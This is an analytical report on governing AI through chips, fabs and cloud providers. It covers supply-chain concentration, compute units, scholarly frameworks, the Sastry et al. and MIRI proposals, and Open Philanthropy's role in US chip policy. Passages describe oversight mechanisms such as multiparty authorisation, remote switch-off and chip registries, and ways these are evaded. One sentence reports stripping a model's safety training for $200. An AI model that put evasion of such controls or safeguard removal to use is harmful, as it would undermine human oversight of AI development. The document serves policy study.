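# Chip suppliers, fabs and cloud providers as levers for AI safety, and who controls them

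## How AI computing power is supplied and what it means to control access to it

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their systems on specialised chips, often many thousands of them working together in a data centre. This computing power, along with the hardware that supplies it, is usually called compute. It reaches developers through a long supply chain, and at several steps only a handful of companies can do the work. ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the leading chips. Nvidia, in California, designs the best-known ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own a large part of the finished hardware and rent much of it to others.

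From about 2018, people who feared severe harm from AI proposed using the concentration of the AI chip supply chain in a few companies to see who was building dangerous systems, and to slow or stop them. They argued that chips are easier to govern than software or ideas. Officials in Washington and elsewhere saw the same companies as a means of holding back rival states, while the companies wanted to sell their products. A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few firms or states control and that is difficult to bypass. Much of the dispute over chips and AI safety concerns who controls the chokepoints and what they use them for.

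### From a chip design to a cloud customer

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H200 or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factories, so other firms manufacture them. In the quarter it reported in August 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion, including $89 billion from data centres, according to Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026). The larger share of the data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

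Some of those customers also design their own chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the growth of AI, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, which together supply the large majority of the world's AI compute. Their exact shares are hard to give because chip companies do not disclose sales consistently, and most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Nvidia is clearly not the only major supplier, though. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI compute than any other company, and Epoch AI attributes that lead to Google's own chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI (2026), Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, planned in 2026 to begin selling them to outside customers such as the AI laboratory Anthropic.

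Chips are made in a fabrication plant, or fab, where a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of circuitry onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the cycle repeats dozens of times. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip. The finest patterns in volume production require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells EUV machines.

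The buyers of those machines include TSMC, the largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all depend on it. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including display drivers and power-control parts that many firms can make, so they probably understate TSMC's dominance in AI chips. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both had devices made with the newest generation of manufacturing, 2-nanometre, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those devices were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and a lead in those does not by itself give Nvidia another place to have its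 largest chips made.

The processor then needs memory close beside it, because it sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. TSMC and a few other firms mount the stacks and the processor side by side on a densely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. Three companies sell HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK hynix of South Korea at 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron of the United States at 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred this from regional export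 statistics, which are a rougher measure than company accounts. The ranking changes quickly, but the number of sellers has stayed at three. CXMT, a Chinese firm, had 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but Counterpoint Research lists no HBM sales for it.

Server assembly comes next. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, and server brands such as Dell and Supermicro, fit the packaged chips onto boards, and the boards into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Several firms compete for this work, so a buyer refused by one can try another. Assemblers matter more for tracking chips than you would expect from their market shares, because each chip leaves them inside a machine with a named buyer.

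The racks go into data centres, which need electricity on the scale of cities. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, by January 2026 the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents and required over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City. H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed relative to the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024; one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch AI, a whole facility typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips because it also has to run servers, networking and cooling.

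A few companies own most of this hardware, and their share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the broader market for renting computing of every kind, Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 67% of enterprise spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* put their shares at 28%, 21% and 14% respectively two quarters earlier. It also lists CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer kind of firm that mainly rents out AI chips), among the ten largest providers, with quarterly revenue that grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years.

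AI developers usually rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use; they rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. The ranges are wide enough that OpenAI's lead over DeepMind may not be real. Most of the world's AI compute is outside these laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had between 20% and 30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A cloud provider that wanted to monitor frontier AI development would have to pick out a few very large customers among many others.

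### Where the shortages are

Suppliers with spare stock have little reason to turn customers away, but in 2026 the makers of advanced chips and memory had little to spare. TrendForce found that AI orders filled TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre production lines in the second quarter. In October, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who took the company's earnings call as a sign that it was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

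Memory is even scarcer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports Counterpoint's finding that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly five times that of a year earlier, while the quantity of memory shipped grew by only about 4%, so almost all of the rise came from higher prices. Part of the cause is demand for memory other than HBM. AI systems that carry out long tasks need more ordinary processors alongside the AI chips. Cloud installations used to have four AI chips for each ordinary processor and now have two, and each ordinary processor in Nvidia's newest racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of conventional memory. Counterpoint expects most of the large new memory plants to open only in 2028. In the meantime, customers are competing to secure supply more than bargaining over price, and SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, as Hsiao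 (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*.

These shortages affect control in two ways. First, when suppliers can't meet all demand, serving one customer means turning away another. At present they mostly make that choice for commercial reasons, by honouring the contracts of customers who booked early and paid well. Second, a shortage makes a chokepoint harder to get around, because a government or company that set out to build a rival chip would still have to queue for memory and for time on an advanced production line.

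### Units: FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP

Rules about compute need something to count. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, that is, one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for fractions and very large quantities. The total computation spent on training a model is a number of FLOP. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse, and the relation between them is the one between distance and speed. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and the chips achieve 40% of their peak on average. The total is

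100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days. A limit on chip speed therefore makes a given training run slower or more expensive, but not impossible.

US export rules grade individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles). An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many, so the product is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a designer from lowering a chip's score simply by quoting its speed in a longer number format. As Epoch AI observes, peak speed usually falls in proportion as bit length rises, so the choice of format seldom changes a comparison. TPP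 reflects a single chip's rated peak speed and leaves out how fast the chip can fetch data from memory and how many chips the buyer has.

AI chips are used both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model, or inference, uses the finished parameters to answer requests. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, and inference takes two FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A model with one trillion parameters, all used for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Running it takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so after 60 trillion tokens inference has used as much computation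 as training did.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running models for its users, who number around a billion. In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and error, a large part of the training consists of the model generating attempts. The same chips can usually do both kinds of work, so a rule about chips affects research, training and inference, while a rule about training compute doesn't cover anything that happens after the model is finished.

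### Three researchers and the scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Market shares describe how hard a supplier is to replace, but they don't explain how one group gets others to accept that they must go through a particular point to get what they want, or why the others sometimes stop accepting it. The French sociologist Michel Callon studied that process. His 1986 paper *Some elements of a sociology of translation* follows three marine researchers who tried to save the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany.

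In the early 1970s the scallop stock at nearby Brest had almost gone, and the catch at St Brieuc was falling. The three researchers had seen a remedy in Japan, where fishery workers hung collectors in the sea for scallop larvae to attach themselves to. The larvae grew there, safe from predators, and the workers later sowed the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether the French species, *Pecten maximus*, would attach itself in the same way. The researchers presented the idea at a conference in Brest in 1972. Callon divides what followed into four "moments", which overlap in practice.

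In problematisation, the researchers defined everyone else's problem so that their own project became its solution. They wrote that the fishermen were ruining themselves by overfishing but cared about their long-term income, that fellow scientists knew nothing about how these scallops develop and would want to learn, and that the scallops needed shelter to survive. By this account, each party could reach its goal only if the three researchers answered the question of whether *Pecten maximus* attaches. Callon calls a position that other actors must go through to get what they want an obligatory passage point, though at this stage the researchers held it only on paper.

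Interessement covers the devices that hold the others in the roles proposed for them, chiefly by weakening their ties to anyone who might offer them a different role. For the larvae, the device was lines of fine-meshed bags that kept off the starfish, the currents and the fishermen's dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, it was a series of meetings, with graphs of the collapsing stock and accounts of the Japanese success. For the scientists, it was conference papers.

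When such devices succeed, the others accept their roles, which is called enrolment. This took bargaining, and the terms varied. The researchers moved their lines to calmer water in the inner bay and stopped using straw and broom as supports because scallops grew more slowly on them. Scientific colleagues agreed that the larvae attached, provided the researchers credited earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion. Callon deliberately uses the same vocabulary for people and shellfish, writing of "negotiations" with the larvae without supposing that scallops have opinions. His point is that the project depended on the behaviour of both, and nobody could be sure of either in advance.

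Mobilisation let a few cases represent a whole population. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops of the bay, a few delegates for all the fishermen, and the handful of colleagues who attended for the scientific community. The larvae were counted, and the counts were plotted as curves on a chart. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, three men could speak for everyone concerned.

Then the alliance broke down. In later years, the larvae did not attach to the researchers' collectors. One Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen broke their delegates' agreement and took the scallops from the first success, which were growing in a protected part of the bay. The researchers' colleagues, the laboratory's director and the funders became sceptical. Callon calls the whole process translation, and describes it as "a process, never a completed accomplishment".

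An obligatory passage point thus differs from a chokepoint. ASML occupies a chokepoint because nobody else sells EUV machines, which would be true even if no one had ever worried about AI. Chips are an obligatory passage point for AI safety only if governments, manufacturers and cloud companies accept the role that safety advocates have given them, and keep accepting it when they could make more money by abandoning it. The fishermen's representatives agreed readily, but their agreement did not bind the fishermen themselves. Similarly, a chip company's agreement to a rule does not determine what its resellers and their customers will do.

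Callon's study is a limited guide because it follows one small project from the viewpoint of its founders, who had no power to compel anyone. States do have that power, and they can use a chokepoint against companies without their consent.

### Cutting off and watching

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that economic networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs having far more connections than other points. They argue that these imbalances last, whereas liberal theorists of globalisation had expected dependence to run in both directions and new hubs to appear over time, which would make coercion unrewarding. In their account, a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit the imbalance in two ways. It can cut an adversary off from what flows through the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Or it can leave the flow alone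 and gather information from it, which they call the panopticon effect, after the prison design in which one guard can observe every cell.

A state with the hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders, and these may let it obtain information but not exclude other countries, or the reverse. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, as long as they agreed with one another. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information even without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion.

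The power to cut off buyers and to observe them varies along the chip supply chain. The main companies answer to different governments: ASML to the Netherlands, TSMC to Taiwan, SK hynix and Samsung to South Korea, and Nvidia and the largest cloud companies to the United States. Cutting a buyer off from several of them therefore takes agreement between states. A company that sells a chip outright normally learns who bought it but little about how it is later used. A cloud company keeps the chip and rents out time on it, so it can see how much a customer uses and can end the service at any time. But if it does, it can no longer observe what the customer is doing, because the customer takes its business elsewhere.

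The liberal objection partly holds in this industry. Google's TPUs are a second hub beside Nvidia, and Samsung gained ground in HBM within a year. But the imbalance at TSMC and ASML has lasted so far, as Farrell and Newman would expect.

### Four questions about control, and three kinds of actor

Put together, the industry figures and the two theories suggest four questions to ask at any point in the chain:

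- Who can refuse access? It may be the company that owns the product, a government that can forbid the sale, or both.
- Who decides what refusal is for? A firm may carry out a refusal whose purpose a ministry has chosen, and an identical refusal can serve to prevent an accident, to hold back a rival army or to keep prices up.
- Who receives the information? A cloud provider may know that a customer is training a very large model while no regulator or outside researcher ever hears of it.
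- Who can go round the point, and at what cost? The cost may be money, delay or worse performance, and for a rich enough buyer it may be acceptable.

Control over access to AI computing power usually involves three kinds of actor. Safety actors are people and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from AI systems, whoever builds them. National-security actors are officials, legislators and agencies whose stated aim is to protect a state against rivals. Commercial actors are companies that design, make, sell or rent chips and act mainly for revenue and market position. Safety and national-security actors may both want to deny chips to a laboratory in a rival country. They differ mainly in that the safety actors' aim gives them an equal reason to restrain a dangerous project at home.

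One organisation can belong to more than one group. Google designs chips, rents them out, and owns DeepMind, a laboratory that publishes research on preventing severe harm from AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from any company for dangerous behaviour, but it is also part of a government that has rivals.

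## The safety case for governing AI through computing power

The proposal to govern AI through its hardware is older than today's chatbots. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that most writing about AI's effects on society mentioned chips only to note their growing power. He thought this neglected where computing takes place and who supplies the machines. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips come from a few factories that officials can monitor. He called hardware "one tangible point of control" for anyone trying to shape AI's social effects.

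Hwang was mainly worried about surveillance, unemployment and conflict between the United States and China, and he had in mind ordinary tools such as export controls, industrial subsidies and technical standards. He also saw two weaknesses. First, training would probably stay in large data centres, but specialised chips would let finished models run on small devices, beyond the reach of cloud companies that might notice misuse and stop it. Second, the point of control might not last, because new methods could reduce the need for computing power, and dependence on scarce hardware would give researchers a reason to look for them.

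### The argument of 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) turned this suggestion into a full argument. Five of its 19 authors, including the first, gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at universities including Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto. The OpenAI staff knew first-hand how a laboratory uses compute, but the rules would also bind their employer. According to the paper, none of the authors' organisations endorsed it, and the authors differed widely over which of its proposed mechanisms, "if any, would be desirable", so it is best read as an account of what compute makes possible.

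The argument has four steps:

1. The most capable AI systems need enormous amounts of compute, and developers who add more of it reliably get more capable systems.
2. Authorities can find, withhold and measure compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people), and only a few companies make it.
3. Rules about the use of finished AI systems would not prevent the most severe harms, so some rules must apply during development.
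4. Compute therefore gives authorities a practical way to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence which projects go ahead, and to enforce rules.

To support the first step, Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two years or so, so much of the growth came from developers spending more. They had good reason to spend more, because researchers have measured "scaling laws", in which a model's errors fall smoothly as its compute, training data and size increase. These laws predict performance on the training task better than they predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

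The second step rests on four properties of compute. One is that it is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A state could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image doesn't show what the machines are computing.

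Compute is also excludable. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. The fourth property is the concentrated supply chain, in which TSMC and ASML are the main bottlenecks.

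The third step in the argument is that governments can't rely on restricting how people sell and use AI, as they do with most products. Sastry and colleagues point out that a finished model is only a file. It is easy to copy, a single copy runs on modest hardware, and a criminal group or a hostile state could steal it and ignore the law. A single use may also do great harm, for instance if the model designs a new pathogen. To train a model, however, even a secretive developer needs a large and conspicuous facility.

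### What an authority could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues call the three resulting capacities visibility, allocation and enforcement, and they sketch four mechanisms for each.

An international registry of AI chips would be one way to gain visibility. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the ledger for chips that were unaccounted for. The registry would depend on the concentrated supply chain, because advanced fabs are so hard to build that nobody could easily make unregistered "ghost chips".

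Allocation means deciding which projects get compute. A government could give cheap computing time to teams working on cyberdefence or pandemic protection, so that defences are ready before the threats arrive. More ambitiously, one or more governments could create a "compute reserve" by buying most or all of the leading AI chips at market price, then selling or leasing them at a pace they judged safe. In one illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months and fills only half of the orders if AI is advancing too quickly for society to adapt. Because the reserve still pays for every chip, manufacturers keep their incentive to build fabs. Sastry and colleagues add that societies have rarely trusted officials to control the pace of an entire technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would be wise.

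For enforcement, they describe multiparty control of risky training runs. Chips would start a very large job only after several parties, perhaps a regulator, an independent auditor and an international body, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. The idea is modelled on the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that requires more than one authorised person to open. This would stop a single reckless developer from going ahead, but it would give every signatory a veto over new technology. The authors call it speculative and say that only extreme circumstances might justify it. It would also require changes to the chips, as would their proposals for remote switch-off and limits on how many chips can work together.

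### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium to show that a control regime of this kind could work. A state that wants a nuclear weapon can mine uranium ore and enrich it, which is slow, expensive and hard to conceal. Inspectors track the material through records, serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits. They focus most on enrichment because it largely determines the "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough material for one weapon. Making chips and then training a model on them is also slow, expensive and open to inspection. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have a single supplier. By comparison, between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

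The paper also explains where the comparison fails. A chip is more like the centrifuge than the uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused. Chips give off no radiation, so border detectors can't pick them up. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many, most of them harmless.

The most damaging difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that someone who obtains a model's weights, the parameters that training produced, no longer needs the training compute, while someone who obtains a weapon's design still needs the nuclear material. One theft or public release can therefore undo years of control over chips, at least for systems of that capability. The nuclear record supports the claim that governments can track scarce hardware across the world for decades, although North Korea still built a bomb. It gives much less reason to think that tracking hardware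 would contain a finished model.

### Using the supply chain to halt AI

Sastry and colleagues discussed slowing AI as one option among many. Others argued that the properties of compute justified a worldwide limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

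The most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods, because nobody knows how to give such a system reliably safe goals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposed that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI everywhere. Governments could build it before agreeing whether to use it, and officials who doubt the extinction argument might still want it as protection against terrorism or an unstable arms race. Barnett and Scher favoured using it, for decades if necessary.

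A treaty text followed six months later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that other states would join. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a separate limit on post-training, the further training of an existing model. Together the two documents give these rules:

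| Activity | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | 16 H100s reach this total in about 18 days |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 16 H100s reach the upper limit in about five years |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | One tenth of the limit on training |
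| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

The times in the table assume 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40% of peak speed. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could cross the lower threshold unnoticed in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the upper one. The upper threshold is low by current standards. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed maximum. Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

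To verify compliance, intelligence and police agencies would first locate existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory declarations, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Owners would then move any cluster above the limit into one of a few monitored facilities. An international technical body would monitor the fabs and approve each sale of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and any fab it did not monitor would have to close.

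The last task is to check what the chips are doing. A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP required. According to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it later. If inspectors could not verify a facility's chips, the facility would have to shut down. Checking how chips are used is technically the least certain part of the plan. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to verify whether a given use of AI is benign or dangerous. For that reason, the draft relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the machines, and only later on tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips.

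States that persisted in trying to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, is offered as an illustration and states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### Better algorithms, hidden chips and separate supply chains

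Hwang questioned how long computing power would remain a point of control, and this has become the main technical objection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast to hold their capability constant, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Before long, inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

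They therefore propose to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The case for governing compute began from the observation that algorithms are hard to control, yet a lasting halt has to control algorithms too. They reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work could show whether those people were obeying the ban. Even so, researchers' ideas have none of the properties that made chips attractive to regulators.

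Sastry and colleagues respond differently to the same trend, arguing that algorithmic progress helps everyone, so the few developers with the most chips will still have the most advanced systems as long as more compute brings more capability. Authorities could regulate those developers even as older capabilities spread to everyone else. On this view, controlling compute can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and society must use that time to prepare its defences.

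Whether a head start of a year or two is enough depends on whether defences can keep up with attacks. Scher and colleagues think they sometimes can't, and give biological weapons as a possible example, where an attack takes few resources and protection is very difficult. If they are right, a delay with no end date is far more valuable than a head start. If defences usually catch up, the head start is sufficient, and it is the milder and less burdensome approach.

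Some systems fall outside both versions. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's language models with a single chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that such narrow or modified models call for other policies. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan relies on large training runs remaining the main source of progress. They saw early signs that this was changing, in models that perform better when they compute for longer before answering.

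Evasion is a more familiar problem. An excluded buyer can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or link together many weaker ones, and over time its government can fund its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues warn that such "decoupling" would reduce everyone's ability to govern AI through compute, even for purposes rival states might agree on. Refusing access may therefore become less effective the more it is used. The MIRI plan avoids part of this problem by making China a founder of the regime, with a veto over its decisions, though states outside the coalition would keep the same incentive.

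The MIRI researchers also criticise milder schemes that would register only newly made chips. Supporters expect new production to dwarf the existing stock within a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government would believe the other had declared all its chips. Their own plan leaves existing chips intact, so a government that broke the agreement might need little time to start a forbidden training run. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, that time might be a decade or more, but the world would lose the AI services it already uses. They chose the shorter time as a compromise.

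### Privacy, concentrated power and the proposed guardrails

The remaining risks on the 2024 list arise if control over compute succeeds. Reports on computing activity can reveal private information and trade secrets, and a central store of these reports would attract spies. Whoever decides who may use large amounts of compute gains power over a resource that much of the economy depends on. Sastry and colleagues cite the critics Thierer and Howard, who warned in 2023 that licences for large-scale AI would shut out competitors, centralise power and let the biggest companies capture their regulators.

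Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails to contain these dangers. They would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, use technologies that confirm compliance without revealing anything else, reserve compute controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, and review the controls at least once a year. They would also require legal safeguards, such as judicial review, public reports, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

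Excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation does most to limit the intrusion. AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The US reporting threshold at the time was 10²⁶ FLOP, which no known model had reached. According to the paper, no consumer, start-up or university laboratory would come near it.

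The halt proposal can't keep to that guardrail because its monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the earlier threshold. At the rental prices Sastry and colleagues used, a run that size would cost about $50,000. MIRI describes sixteen H100-equivalents as about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Reassurances about the modest scope of compute governance in 2024 therefore don't apply to the version that would stop superintelligence.

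Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the controls they propose, but they think continuing on the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence. This argument persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else has little reason to accept the surveillance and the restrictions on research. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk of lasting authoritarian rule under a halt as medium, and they call central control of compute a major source of that risk.

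### The missing premise

If the four steps hold, whoever controls the supply of compute can observe, steer and restrain AI development. None of the four properties of compute makes this power more useful for one purpose than another, so to conclude that it would make AI safer, one must also assume that the controller will use it to prevent severe harm. Sastry and colleagues never state this assumption. They come closest when they define "policymakers" as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", including national-security officials and decision-makers at AI companies.

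Their own survey of existing policy gives little support for the assumption. As of early 2024, they found four ways governments were already intervening in compute: subsidies for domestic chipmaking, subsidised access for researchers, export controls, and reporting rules for very large training runs. They attributed most of this to states that wanted to prosper from AI and prevent misuse by their adversaries. Only the reporting rules applied to dangerous projects at home.

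The guardrails don't supply the missing premise either, because they limit an authority's power without directing how it uses that power. A court can stop a regulator from demanding too much information, but it is much less likely to make a government refuse chips to its own leading laboratory. Sastry and colleagues recognize this problem in cloud companies, which have a profit motive to grant access too freely. They suggest that a regulator should set the conditions instead, which assumes that the regulator's motives are better.

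The MIRI researchers are more open about what their plans need from governments. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they hope leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Under their proposed treaty, the two governments would run the executive council by unanimous consent, so each could block an inspection of its own facilities and leave the other to rely on its intelligence services. Barnett and Scher leave open who should control the Off Switch, and describe winning over decision-makers as the hardest part of building it. In Callon's terms, the researchers have defined everyone's problem so that chips are the solution, but the governments have not yet accepted the roles assigned to them.

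Governments may also accept only part of the role. Barnett and Scher mention tight export controls on AI chips and subsidies for American AI development among the measures that might make a halt easier, since a US government could more readily stop projects on its own territory. They note that some such measures may speed up AI development. A government intent on beating its rivals would have its own reasons to adopt both measures and would not need to follow them with a halt.

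## How safety-minded funders and researchers entered US chip policy

In 2024, when Sastry and colleagues published their case for governing compute, the United States had already been restricting China's access to AI chips for more than a year. Several of the officials who designed those restrictions had come from a think tank that owed its existence to Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how donations and careers can do the most good, and many effective altruists share its worry about AI.

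### The grants

In January 2019 the foundation recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that government decisions could greatly change the risks from AI and that officials would need good advice. It also worried that people in national security were "often overly focused on technological superiority". It thought some of the gravest dangers would come from accidents or from unintended effects such as an arms race, and that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make both much worse.

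CSET's published goals included preparing staff and students for "key roles within the policy community", so sending people into government was part of the plan from the beginning. The foundation also listed its concerns that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security, and that the case for the grant depended heavily on one man.

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy valued his standing among defence and intelligence officials. It also believed he was unusually attentive to the dangers of new technologies and shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money.

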